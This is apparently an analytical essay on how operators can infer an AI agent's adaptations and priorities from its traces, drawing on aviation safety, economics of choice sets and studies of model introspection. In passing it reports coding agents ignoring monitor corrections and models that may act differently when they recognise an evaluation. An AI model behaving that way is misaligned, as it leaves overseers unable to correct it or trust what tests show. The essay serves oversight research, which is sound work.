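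*Understanding Pilot Resilient Performance in Weather Risk Management* (Holbrook, 2024) reports on one crew. Analysts divided the crew's account into 100 statements and judged that 33% described something not readily observable. They also judged that 20%, possibly including some of the same statements, described useful actions that formal training did not directly cover. One crew is too few for a general estimate, but the accounts show what kinds of thing a recording leaves out. In one case, a captain expected a wet runway and suggested a different setting for the automatic brakes, and the first officer agreed. The first officer had been thinking about the wind and choosing between two flap settings, while the captain was more worried about whether the weather would change altogether. A recording would contain only the settings they ended up with.

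Another captain described hearing from a flight attendant that a passenger was barricaded in a lavatory, and deciding to concentrate on getting away from the weather and deal with the cabin later. In flight data, this decision would look the same as forgetting about the passenger.

Anticipation also makes events harder to mark, even in a simulator where the researchers plan the disturbances. Fettrow and colleagues marked some events by the time of a call from air traffic control, but a crew that foresaw the problem may have altered the timing of that call. The researchers therefore planned to have experts identify and classify the events from the recordings. According to Aviation Week's *A New Approach To Resilient Performance In Aviation Safety*, a team from NASA and Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University is now coding the simulator sessions and the pilots' reviews of them for signs of resilient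 performance.

Anticipation is scarce in written safety reports too. In *Uncovering Resilient Behavior in the Aviation Safety Reporting System*, Matthews (2025) used a language model to search 254,126 reports. The model extracted 146,517 passages about responding to events but only 244 about anticipating them. It may have missed many passages about anticipation. But people usually file these reports after something has gone wrong, so a pilot who successfully anticipates a problem may have nothing to report.

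### The same designs applied to AI agents

In the invented example of the online shop, an analyst could train a similar model on traces from earlier incidents, some of which led to long outages. The model's score would presumably be high before the restart and fall after it. That would be evidence that the restart reduced the danger, but the analyst still would not know whether the agent had considered a rollback.

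The trace also contains a wait that may have been discretionary. After the restart, about a minute passed before the agent checked the service again. If the same delay occurred in most incidents, the agent might be giving the service time to settle, or the program that runs the agent might impose the delay.

Researchers have already built such scores for agents. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) estimates the probability of failure at each turn from labels for whole runs, using multiple-instance learning, the same general method as NASA's. *PrefixGuard* (2026) also learns from final outcomes. Both systems are meant to warn of failure while a run is in progress. To find adaptations, an analyst would instead apply them to successful runs and look for a score that rose and then fell.

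Risk scores may not be accurate enough to detect adaptations. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a method by Cho and colleagues that, given complete runs, achieved an AUC of 0.941 on a set of telecom support tasks but 0.799 for a coding agent. Prediction partway through a run can be harder. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested several measures of an agent's uncertainty on difficult research questions and found that they were of limited use before the end. An agent with low confidence might switch to a new line of search and succeed. Such a switch may be the kind of adaptation an analyst wants to find, but a fall in the risk score is weak evidence of it if high scores often don't predict failure.

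The choice of baseline matters at least as much. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that, for every coding agent it studied, failed runs were longer on average than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when different agents attempted the same task, the successful ones took more steps. The first result may partly reflect task difficulty, since harder tasks take longer and fail more often. An analyst who used all successful runs as the baseline could therefore mistake the ordinary response to a hard task for an adaptation.

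Comparing runs of the same model on the same task removes this problem, and *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* uses that comparison to test how well monitors predict failure. The same comparison isn't possible in aviation, where nobody can repeat an approach with the same crew in the same weather.

A coding agent's first edit is closer to the control check, since the agent must edit the code at some point but can usually choose how much to read first. *Beyond Resolution Rates* found that agents that made their first edit later tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.68 across agents). Claude Opus 4.5 started editing at step 9.4 on average and Claude 3 Opus at step 0. Within each agent, however, the trend was almost flat, and the paper calls the agents' strategies "task-agnostic". Each agent seems to follow its own habit, which may be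 a good one, rather than adapt to the task.

### Recoveries and workarounds in agent traces

Recovery from an error is easier to detect because the trace contains a baseline. If a command fails and the agent then tries a different one, the analyst can see both the failure and the change in behaviour. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, found that agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs. Visible error signals appeared at similar rates in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one while recovery was still possible in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed runs.

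This is good evidence that agents adapt during successful runs. It is less certain that responding to errors caused the success, since some errors are easier to understand and repair than others. Researchers also need to know how a run continued before they can label its errors. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026), for example, divides a run at the first critical error that the agent never corrected, so the same mistake can fall on either side of the division depending on what the agent did later.

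An outside correction shows the analyst when conditions changed. In *Wink* (2026), researchers read runs in which a system had detected a coding agent misbehaving and sent it a correction. When the agent failed to recover, the most common reason was that it disregarded the instruction (37% of cases). Because the researchers knew what the agent had been told, they could tell whether it changed its behaviour after the correction or carried on as before.

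Workarounds are harder to interpret. *Gym-Anything* (2026) analysed 2,981 runs in which agents operated ordinary software through its screens and menus. A language model summarised each run without being told whether it had passed, which should reduce the hindsight bias that Fischhoff described, although a complete run may give the result away. Agents abandoned the screen for a command line or another tool in 38% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. This implies that about 13% of runs with a switch succeeded, compared with 29% of the rest. Switching may have made failure more likely, or agents may have switched mainly when the task was already going badly. To tell which, we would need to know how the same runs would have gone if the agents had kept using the screen.

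Agent traces have no good equivalent for several features of flight data. Every landing aircraft passes through 1,000 feet, and the same 60 or so variables describe each approach, but step 20 of one agent's run may have nothing in common with step 20 of another's. A fixed rule about speed defines an exceedance, whereas an agent's success often depends on a test that may be incomplete. Developers also replace models frequently, so a baseline built from last spring's runs may describe a different agent from the current one.

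Chance also complicates detection, because a new action after an error might have occurred without the error. An analyst needs to know how much the agent's behaviour normally varies at that point before calling the difference an adaptation.

Searching for recoveries also favours agents that make errors. An agent that reads the documentation first and so avoids a faulty command may have adapted earlier and better than one that runs the command and repairs the damage, but its trace contains no error for the search to find.

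## Can trade-offs be inferred from a sequence of actions?

If a rollback was available, the engineer in the restart example can say that the restart gave up safety for speed. The engineer might go further and say that the agent cares more about speed than safety. This claim about the agent's priorities is more useful to an operator, who can use it to predict what the agent will do on other nights. But it also depends on which options the agent considered.

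### Revealed preference and the missing menu

Economists infer priorities from choices by a method called revealed preference, which goes back to Paul Samuelson's work in 1938. A shopper who buys tea when coffee costs the same presumably likes tea at least as much as coffee. An economist who sees enough of the shopper's purchases at different prices can estimate, without asking, how much tea the shopper would give up for a cup of coffee.

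The inference fails if the shop had run out of coffee, or if the shopper never saw it. As Molinari explains in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), Charles Manski pointed out in 1977 that researchers often know what people chose but not the options they chose from, which economists call the choice set. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons why the choice set may be unknown. Sometimes the data are incomplete. For example, a researcher studying where students enrol may not know which colleges admitted them. In other cases the choice set exists only in someone's mind. A researcher can be sure that a computer buyer had not heard of every model on sale, but cannot observe which ones the buyer had heard of. An engineer reading a default trace can have both problems.

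Barseghyan and colleagues describe two extremes, one in which a person considered every feasible option, so the choice reveals that they preferred the chosen option to all the others, and one in which they considered only one option, so the choice reveals nothing about their preferences. Similarly, if an agent went straight from "out of memory" to a restart without considering any other action, the restart would reveal nothing about how the agent weighs speed against safety.

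Insurance research shows how much estimates of people's preferences can depend on which options they are assumed to have considered. Earlier studies of insurance choices had estimated levels of risk aversion that seemed implausibly high. Barseghyan and colleagues examined households' choices of deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays, in car collision insurance. Without assuming that every household had considered every deductible, they found that low levels of risk aversion could explain the choices. At least a quarter of households could be effectively neutral about risk, but the model could explain the purchases only if more than three in four households had chosen from a limited set of deductibles.

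Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle (2021), in *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration*, reached a different conclusion about such customers. They used a more specific model of how households come to consider an option, applied it to three kinds of car and home insurance, and estimated that households are strongly risk averse on average. An insurer would plan differently depending on which study it had read, although the findings do not strictly conflict. The first is that low risk aversion is enough to explain the data, while the second is a single estimate that relies on further assumptions.

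### One restart, three conclusions

People and agents do not always choose the best option they have considered, so researchers often use a formula in which better options are merely more likely. The probability of choosing option *c* from the choice set *C* is

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)), with the sum taken over every option c′ in *C*.

Here r(c) is the reward, which measures how good the option is by the chooser's own standards, and β measures how reliably the chooser picks good options. Every option is equally likely if β is 0, and the chooser almost always takes the best one if β is very large. The sum includes every option in the choice set, including those not taken, whether or not they left any sign in the record.

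*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports that economists and machine-learning researchers arrived at this formula separately. Economists use it to predict how people would respond to a new policy. Machine-learning researchers use it in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, often so that a robot can learn a task from demonstrations. Economists explain the apparent randomness in behaviour by assuming that the chooser knows things the analyst does not, whereas machine-learning researchers build a tendency towards varied behaviour into the model.

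The engineer needs scores to apply the formula to the restart. In the table below, invented like the rest of the example, reward is w × safety + (1 − w) × speed, where w is 0.8 for a cautious agent and 0.2 for a hasty one. "Rebuild" means replacing the service with a fresh, untested copy, which would end the failures soonest but might lose orders.

| Option | Safety | Speed | Reward if cautious | Reward if hasty |
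|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Roll back | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rebuild | −1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

Suppose that β is 5 and that, before reading the trace, the engineer thinks the agent is equally likely to be cautious or hasty. The restart contributes exp(5 × 0.8) = 54.6 to the sum for a hasty agent and exp(5 × 0.2) = 2.72 for a cautious one. The rest of the sum depends on the other option. Because the two types were equally likely at the start, the probability that an agent that restarted is hasty equals a hasty agent's chance of restarting divided by both types' chances added together.

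| Other option | Chance of a restart if hasty | Chance of a restart if cautious | Probability of "hasty" after a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back | 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.72) = 0.953 | 2.72 / (2.72 + 54.6) = 0.047 | 0.953 / (0.953 + 0.047) = 95% |
| Do nothing | 54.6 / (54.6 + 1) = 0.982 | 2.72 / (2.72 + 1) = 0.731 | 0.982 / (0.982 + 0.731) = 57% |
| Rebuild | 54.6 / (54.6 + 148.4) = 0.269 | 2.72 / (2.72 + 0.08) = 0.971 | 0.269 / (0.269 + 0.971) = 22% |

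The same tool call, a restart, can be strong evidence of haste, almost no evidence, or fair evidence of caution, depending on the alternative. If the alternative was to do nothing, hasty and cautious agents would both usually restart, so the restart hardly distinguishes them. If the alternative was a rebuild, a hasty agent would probably have chosen it, so the restart suggests caution. An engineer who considers the three alternatives equally likely, and unrelated to the agent's priorities, would only raise the probability that the agent is hasty from 50% to 56%.

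Collecting more traces does not correct a wrong assumption about which options the agent had. Suppose the agent restarts the service in three similar incidents. If the engineer assumes that it rejected a rollback each time, the estimated probability that the agent is hasty rises to 99.99%. If the agent was actually choosing between a restart and doing nothing, the three restarts justify a probability of only 71%.

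The value of β is also an assumption. If β is 1 instead of 5, a single choice of a restart over a rollback gives 65% rather than 95%, because a less reliable chooser might have picked either.

A run also contains a series of choices, and an agent may take one action for the sake of another. In the models that Rawat and Rust review, the chooser values an action by its immediate reward plus the expected value of what can follow:

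Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[V(s′)]

Here *s* is the current situation, *a* the action and s′ the situation it leads to. V is the value of being in a situation, and γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Q replaces r in the choice formula, so the options at later decision points affect how an analyst should interpret the first decision. A cautious agent might restart at 02:14 to get customers paying again, intending to roll back the release at 02:20 if the memory fills up. The restart would then be part of a safe plan, but an analyst who scored it alone would mistake it for haste.

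### When the analyst assumes the wrong options

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about a person's choice set, the options the person was choosing from. In one example, a shopper notices only an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that thinks the shopper also saw a cheaper, fuller packet concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more.

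Some mistakes about the choice set can be detected, because the person chooses an option missing from the set the robot assumed. Freedman and colleagues divided the rest into five classes, according to how the assumed set relates to the actual one and where the best option lies. They tested these classes on four simulated grids of 20 by 20 squares, with lava on some squares. A simulated person chose the best route in its own choice set. A simulated robot then used the noisy-choice formula to infer how much the person minded lava and long journeys, and planned its own route. Regret is the reward the robot lost compared with a robot given the person's true choice set. Negative regret means the robot with the wrong set did better.

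| Class | Assumed set compared with actual set | Where the best option is | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too small | In both | 0.04 |
| A2 | Too large | In both | −0.04 |
| A3 | Partly different | In both | −0.001 |
| B2 | Too large | Only in the assumed set | 0.228 |
| B3 | Partly different | Only in the assumed set | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong choice set often did no harm. The high average for B3 came from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. In one B3 example, the person had only two poor routes to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. All the other routes in the robot's assumed set were shorter and crossed less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted a long journey with as much lava as possible, the opposite of the truth.

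The restart can produce the same reversal. Suppose a cautious agent never noticed the rollback option and restarted the service instead of doing nothing. The engineer assumes that it chose between a restart and a rollback. A cautious agent would have preferred the rollback, so the engineer becomes 95% sure that the agent is hasty.

A1 and A2 are mirror images. For such pairs, Freedman and colleagues proved that if the person would choose the same option from either set, using the first set when the second is correct raises regret by exactly as much as the opposite mistake lowers it. The expected regret is therefore zero if both mistakes are equally common.

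This result helps little when investigating an incident. It doesn't apply if the agent would have chosen differently from the longer list, and whether it would have is often what the engineer wants to know. The mistakes are also unlikely to be balanced, because an engineer who has read the procedures and knows how the incident ended will probably add options the agent missed more often than leave out options it considered.

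Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, because this makes the harmless class A2 more likely and the harmful class B3 less likely. By contrast, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend assuming a small one. They consider a user who controls a robot arm by joystick and cannot help spilling some coffee. If the robot assumes the user could have made any movement, it may infer that the user wanted to spill. They proved that, in the worst case, a robot that overestimates the choice set learns the wrong reward, while one that underestimates it learns nothing. Their method compares each demonstration only with similar or simpler movements, and it inferred people's aims better than existing methods in simulations and a user study.

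The two groups also disagree about confidence. In the simulations by Freedman and colleagues, robots that assumed too small a set of options tended to be overconfident, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey proved that such robots are too cautious. The results may differ because the proof assumes a person who always chooses the best available option, while the simulated robots allowed for noise.

Their advice also serves different aims, since Freedman and colleagues were concerned mainly with average performance, and Jonnavittula and Losey with the worst case. In the restart example, an engineer who assumes that the agent considered only the restart learns nothing and keeps the probability of "hasty" at 50%. An engineer who assumes that it considered all four options raises that probability to 85%, and will be badly wrong if the agent is cautious and overlooked the rollback. If an engineer is deciding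 whether to retrain an agent for recklessness, it seems better to start with the small set and add an option only when there is evidence that the agent considered it.

### Goals and flaws in planning

Even a complete list of options would not be enough to determine the agent's priorities. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the result of a reward and a planner, which turns goals into actions and includes any systematic mistakes. They show that even an observer who knew exactly what someone would do in every situation could attribute any reward to that person by choosing a suitable planner.

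At least three such explanations fit the restart. The agent may value speed and plan well. It may value slowness and plan so badly that it always picks the action that serves its goal least. Or it may have no goal and follow a rule to restart whatever runs out of memory. The last explanation is quite plausible for an AI agent, because training could have produced such a habit, though it sounds perverse for a human engineer.

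Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual preference for simpler explanations does not rule out strange ones. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A rule-following planner with an empty reward is barely more complex than a description of the behaviour itself. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds very little complexity, so a goal and its exact opposite are about equally simple. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", or beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone cannot supply them.

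Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the strange explanations are simple, but they only conjecture, for informal reasons, that the sensible explanation is more complicated. The sensible explanation might turn out to be the shortest of all. Even then, its reversed version would be only slightly longer, so a preference for simplicity would favour the right answer by a small margin.

Another reply is to accept that assumptions are necessary and look for mild ones. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give the example of a student who allows a month for a paper that should need two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student did not want to miss it, and probably underestimated the work. To infer such flaws from data, Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assume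 either that the person is close to optimal or that the researcher already knows the person's goal in some of the tasks. In their experiments, learning the flaw could work better than assuming the wrong one, but they had to represent the planner with a neural network, and its inaccuracies outweighed the benefit of learning.

Knowing how a person is biased helps a great deal in inferring their goals. According to *Human irrationality* (2021), treating a systematically biased person as if their errors were random can be worse than making no inference at all. But a robot with the correct model of the bias can learn more about the person's goals than it could if they behaved perfectly rationally.

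The same difficulty affects attempts to recover the rewards that developers used to train language models. *Learning from Failures* (2025) notes that infinitely many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and that earlier work applying inverse reinforcement learning to language models has this problem.

An operator can approximate the known goals in Shah and colleagues' work by writing down the goals the agent should follow. If the instructions put a lasting repair ahead of speed and the agent still restarts the service, the choice more likely reflects its planning than its goals. This assumes that the agent adopted the goal it was given, but the coding agents in *Wink* sometimes disregarded direct corrections.

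### What an operator can do about it

Solving Armstrong and Mindermann's problem requires assumptions, but better data can do much to solve the problem of unknown options. The most direct remedy is to vary the agent's options and know what they are. Suppose an agent always picks the best option it has considered. If it restarts the service when the only alternative is a rollback, *w* must be below 1/2, and if it restarts when the only alternative is a rebuild, *w* must be above 1/3. Together, the two choices place *w* between 1/3 and 1/2, a narrower range than either choice could establish alone.

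In travel, the options vary naturally because each trip offers a different set of routes, and a road map shows what they are. Rawat and Rust describe a project that inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to improve the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. A map does not show which routes the driver knew about, but that matters less for recommending a good route than for explaining why the driver took another.

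An operator can vary menus more freely than most economists can, by granting and withdrawing permissions in a copy of the shop's systems. This controls the feasible set. To ensure that an option is also in the consideration set, the operator can describe it in the prompt and ask the agent to choose. But this tests what the agent does when someone points out the rollback, which nobody did on the night in question.

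Repeated choices can reveal choice sets even when nobody controls what those sets contain. If few shoppers ever buy a certain cereal but those who do buy it often, most shoppers probably never consider it, and those who do like it. If many shoppers buy it occasionally, they probably all consider it and usually prefer something else. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2019) formalizes this reasoning and proves that, with at least three choices from each decision-maker, a researcher can recover how common each choice set is and how people choose within it.

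Three choices are enough only if each decision-maker's choice set stays the same throughout, every option in it has some chance of being chosen, and few choice sets are possible. Four options can form 15 choice sets, and with three choices per person the method can handle at most four of them. If any of the 15 might occur, Aguiar and Kashaev's general guarantee requires 2 × 4 + 1 = 9 choices from each person. The choices must also be independent of one another once the choice set is fixed. If each choice may depend on the previous one, the minimum rises from three to five.

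An operator can easily obtain repeated choices by resampling, but the agent may not consider the same options each time. The model might notice the option to roll back in one run and miss it in the next. If it rolls back in 10% of runs, it may notice the option only in those runs and always take it, or notice it in every run and usually reject it. Within a single run, the model is more likely to keep considering an option once it has mentioned it, but then each choice affects the next.

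An operator also cannot rely on waiting until the agent has shown all its options. Jonnavittula and Losey calculated that a person with two options, one clearly better, and a β of 5 has at most a 29% chance of showing the worse option at least once in 50 demonstrations.

Some variables affect whether a person considers an option without affecting how much they like it. Aguiar and Kashaev give the example of advertising, which can make people aware of a product without changing their tastes. An operator could move the rollback tool from the end of the tool list to the beginning, or add a line to the status report saying that the previous release is still available. If the agent then starts rolling back releases, it had probably been overlooking the option. But the agent may read the added line as a hint about what the operator wants. Moving the tool is safer because it adds no new content,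 although the agent could also treat the order of the list as a recommendation.

The reverse test changes how attractive an option is without changing how much attention it gets. Barseghyan and colleagues used price differences this way in their study of three kinds of insurance. For an AI agent, an operator could cut the time a rollback takes from ten minutes to one. An agent that had been rejecting rollbacks as too slow should begin to choose them, while one that never considered them should not change its behavior. The test requires that an agent considering a rollback can find out how long it takes, for instance by querying a tool. Printing the time in every status report would draw attention to the option and spoil the comparison.

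When none of this is possible, an analyst can still report a range. This approach is called partial identification. Molinari describes it as starting from the data and showing how each added assumption narrows the answer. In the insurance study that allowed for unknown menus, Barseghyan and colleagues assumed only that every household had considered some minimum number of options. If there are *n* feasible options and a person considers at least *k* of them, the chosen option must be among the person's best *n* − *k* + 1.

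Suppose the agent in the restart example always picks the best option it considers. If it considered all four options, the restart was its favourite and *w* lies between 1/3 and 1/2. If we know only that it considered at least three, the restart need only have been among its best two, which is true for every value of *w* from 0 to 1, so nothing about the agent's priorities can be inferred from the restart. The bounds become useful again when there are many choices from different menus, or when a log shows that the agent looked at a particular option.

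Researchers have begun to infer ranges of possible rewards for agents that use tools. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) works with the full set of rewards that could explain the behaviour of several imperfect demonstrators. In one of its experiments, a language model solves arithmetic problems with five tools, such as addition and division, in chains of up to five calls. An analyst can list every possible sequence of calls in this experiment, but could not do so for an agent with a shell.

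All these tests also assume that the agent behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that when a model can recognise an evaluation and adapt to it, the usual conditions for inferring its goals no longer hold. An agent that rolls back releases in a test environment might restart services in production, so an operator should check that the agent's choices in tests match its choices in ordinary traces where the options were similar.

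### Is "preference" the right word?

An operator can describe an agent's choices without mentioning preferences, for example by saying that it restarts the service in 80% of runs when memory is full after a release. Economists call this a reduced-form description. It is good enough for predicting what the agent will do in conditions like those already seen. According to Rawat and Rust, economists estimate preferences when they need to predict the effect of a change with no close precedent, such as a new tax. An operator has the same reason to estimate an agent's preferences before giving it a tool it has never had.

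The operator can test for a preference by estimating *w* from the agent's choices on some menus and using it to predict choices on others. If one value predicts them well, it is reasonable to speak of a preference for speed. If *w* changes when someone rewords the alert or reorders the tools, "preference" implies a consistency that the agent lacks, and "tendency" is safer. People can fail such tests too. In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods.

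Passing the test would not show that the model has anything like a human desire. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) uses the terms "goals" and "beliefs" in an "as if" sense, as one might say that a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. That description is justified if it predicts what the bear does, whether or not the bear has any such belief.

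Bellot and colleagues also show that such predictions have limits. In one example, an AI system has learned exactly how two treatments affect a disease and blood pressure in one group of patients, and it always aims for the best result. A doctor wants to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. The paper constructs two internal models of the disease that agree perfectly with everything the system has seen and done, but imply that different treatments are better for the new patients. The system's goal is the same under both models, and its past behaviour does not reveal which one it has learned. Likewise, an operator who had correctly established that an agent puts safety first could still be wrong about whether it will use a new rollback tool, because that also depends on which action the agent believes to be safe.

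## Can the worker be asked afterwards what else was considered?

An operator who wants to know whether an agent considered a rollback could ask it. People who study human work have asked workers such questions for decades. They have developed careful ways of asking, but have also found that workers' answers are sometimes wrong.

### The critical decision method

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method in the 1980s, largely through interviews with firefighters. The interviewer takes an experienced worker through one difficult incident several times, in more detail each time. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, describe the main steps:

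1. The worker and the interviewer choose an incident, usually from the previous three months, that someone with less experience might have handled badly.
2. The worker tells the story with as few interruptions as possible.
3. The interviewer puts the events in order on a timeline, and the worker usually draws a map.
4. They go through the incident again, and the interviewer asks what the worker noticed and when the worker's understanding of the situation changed.
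5. At each decision point, the interviewer asks about other courses of action.

In the last step, the interviewer asks "What other options were considered?", which is about the consideration set. The interviewer also asks how a less experienced person might have acted, and what might have happened if the worker had not acted. Answers to those questions may describe feasible options that the worker never thought of. Klein and MacGregor count both kinds of alternative when they mark a decision point, so an analyst who wants to keep them apart must note which question produced each option.

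Interviewers still use the method. *Insights on Public Health Professionals Non-technical Skills in an Emergency Response* applied it to ten specialists who had worked on emergencies such as Ebola outbreaks. PagerDuty, which sells software for managing computer incidents, draws on it in its advice on interviewing the engineers involved, because much of their reasoning isn't recorded in the logs.

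Cued recall gives the worker a reminder of the event, such as the cockpit video that NASA's researchers showed to pilots the next day. It may matter who supplies the reminder. *Supporting Witnesses and Victims to Invoke Episodic Retrieval Mode* (2026) found in an experiment that eyewitnesses who produced their own cues, by sketching or describing the scene, recalled more correct details and made fewer errors than those whom an interviewer guided through imagining it. This supports letting workers describe what happened before anyone asks about particular options.

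In the think-aloud method, workers say what they are thinking while they work, so they don't have to remember anything afterwards. But a commander who is giving orders over a radio can't use this method.

### Experts who considered only one option

In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) used an early version of Klein's method to interview 26 fire officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 incidents. They had predicted that commanders under time pressure would compare just two options, but most commanders did not compare options at all.

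Klein and colleagues analysed 156 decision points. At 127 of them, officers recognised a familiar type of situation and took the action that normally goes with it. More than one option came up at only 28, and officers compared options at 16 (or 18, according to a table in the same study). Many officers said they had not made a decision. The interviewers often had to suggest alternatives themselves, or ask what a foolish beginner might have done.

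Klein and colleagues called their explanation the recognition-primed decision model. An experienced commander recognises the type of fire, and this brings to mind goals, expectations, signs to watch for and a typical response. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the response, and if it seems likely to fail, changes it or moves on to the next most typical one. The commander takes the first response that seems good enough.

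One rescue involved both rejected and unnoticed options. A semi-conscious woman was hanging from the supports of a road sign on a highway overpass. The commander thought of the usual harness but rejected it because it fastens from the front and the woman was face down. A rescue strap had the same drawback, and the commander could not think of a simple way to use it differently. The fourth idea was a belt that firefighters use on ladders, and the commander ordered the crew to use it. All this took less than a minute. The belt was too big and the woman slipped through it, but a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised only afterwards that a rope tied to her wrists would have been better.

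In another incident, an officer sent a hose crew into a burning house through the front. The interviewers asked about spraying water through the back windows. The officer had never considered it, but could explain at once that it would have driven the fire further into the house. If the interviewers had asked only what was wrong with spraying through the back windows, they might have concluded that the officer had rejected that option during the fire.

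A record that lists no alternatives may therefore be accurate, because the decision-maker may not have considered any. In that case, the officer's choice of the front door would not show what the officer preferred at that moment, since training may have settled the trade-off years earlier.

The counts depend on what officers remembered, and an officer could have forgotten an option that came to mind briefly. Klein and colleagues also inferred many details and did not formally measure whether different coders agreed. But they pressed officers for comparisons first and accepted other descriptions only when officers insisted, so the result probably isn't due to officers telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

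People may deliberate between options more often when the work is unfamiliar. During a week-long fire at an oil pumping station, which was unlike anything the local crews had seen, officers did so at 8 of 22 decision points, compared with 10 of 134 in the other incidents.

### When to believe people's accounts

The best-known challenge to such interviews is a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, "Telling More Than We Can Know". In one of their studies, shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, none of the shoppers mentioned position, and almost all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory about why anyone would act that way, without noticing that they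 are doing so.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in "Verbal Reports as Data" (1980) that the reliability of a report depends on what the researcher asks for and when. People can report fairly accurately what they are attending to if they are asked at the time or very soon afterwards. They have to guess when asked about something they never attended to, or when asked for a general explanation. They can report little about steps that have become automatic through practice.

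Under these rules, "Did you think of using the harness?" is a better question than "Why did you use the belt?", because the thought either was or was not in the commander's mind. Klein and colleagues cite this debate and say they avoided simply asking why. But their interviews did not meet the timing condition, since more than a third of the incidents were over a year old.

### What changes when the worker is a model

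Suppose the engineer in the restart example opens the stored conversation the next morning and adds the question "Did you consider rolling back the release?" The model replies that it did, but that a restart was faster and less risky. The model produced this answer differently from how a fire officer could have produced a similar one.

A language model generates each answer from the text it is given and has no separate memory of the night. If the same model reprocesses the complete original conversation, its new answer can draw on internal states much like those behind the restart. A newer version of the model does not have those states, and neither does a model that receives only a summary or a default trace.

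Even when the states are available, the model may not use them. Any model that knows why engineers often prefer restarts could write the same reply from the trace alone. Asking about the rollback may also bring it up for the first time, and language models tend to agree with their users. Fire officers, by contrast, often rejected the interviewers' suggestions.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses four criteria for deciding whether a model's report about an internal state is introspective. The report must be accurate, and it must be grounded, meaning that it would have been different if the state had been. The state's influence on the report must stay inside the model, so a model that works out its state by reading its own earlier output does not qualify. Finally, the report must come from a representation of the state, not from a direct translation of the state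 into words.

A model's report about itself can be accurate without being grounded in what it describes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because its developers trained it to, without inspecting its own structure. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) cites the same concern. The agent's reply to the engineer would be true if it had considered a rollback, but it might have given the same reply if it had not.

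### Experiments on self-knowledge

The October 2026 review *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the evidence as mixed on whether models have special access to their own inner states. The studies test models in different ways, and some tests are much closer than others to the engineer's question.

Some studies test whether a model can detect a change in its internal activity by adding a pattern that represents a concept and asking the model whether anything seems unusual. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* found that models can report such changes accurately, but not consistently. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added cases in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four openly available models often mistook these for changes to their internal activity, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. The models may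 have detected something odd without being able to identify what it was.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* is more favourable, finding signs that models process information about the disturbance before they answer, rather than converting it directly into words. The dispute is still open, but noticing a pattern that a researcher has just inserted is very different from recalling an option rejected 40 steps ago.

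Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models seemed to read their own internal states. In one, the prompt contradicted a fact the model had learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and the model had to predict how strongly its internal activity favoured that fact. Llama 3-70B chose the correct level out of three 46% of the time. A simple classifier given only two names from each example, such as "France" and "Rome", was correct 50% of the time. The model could therefore have reached its score without reading its internal states.

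An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues discuss, comes closer to studying trade-offs. The researchers trained models to give randomly chosen weights to the features of a decision, then asked the models to state those weights. The stated and actual weights correlated at 0.54 in one model and 0.50 in another. The models could not have guessed random weights from common sense. But they may have learned a fact about themselves during training, which would not let them observe a particular decision.

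Most of the evidence on the engineer's problem concerns changed inputs. If a model can identify what influenced its answer, it should be able to predict how it would answer without that influence, or at least help someone else predict it.

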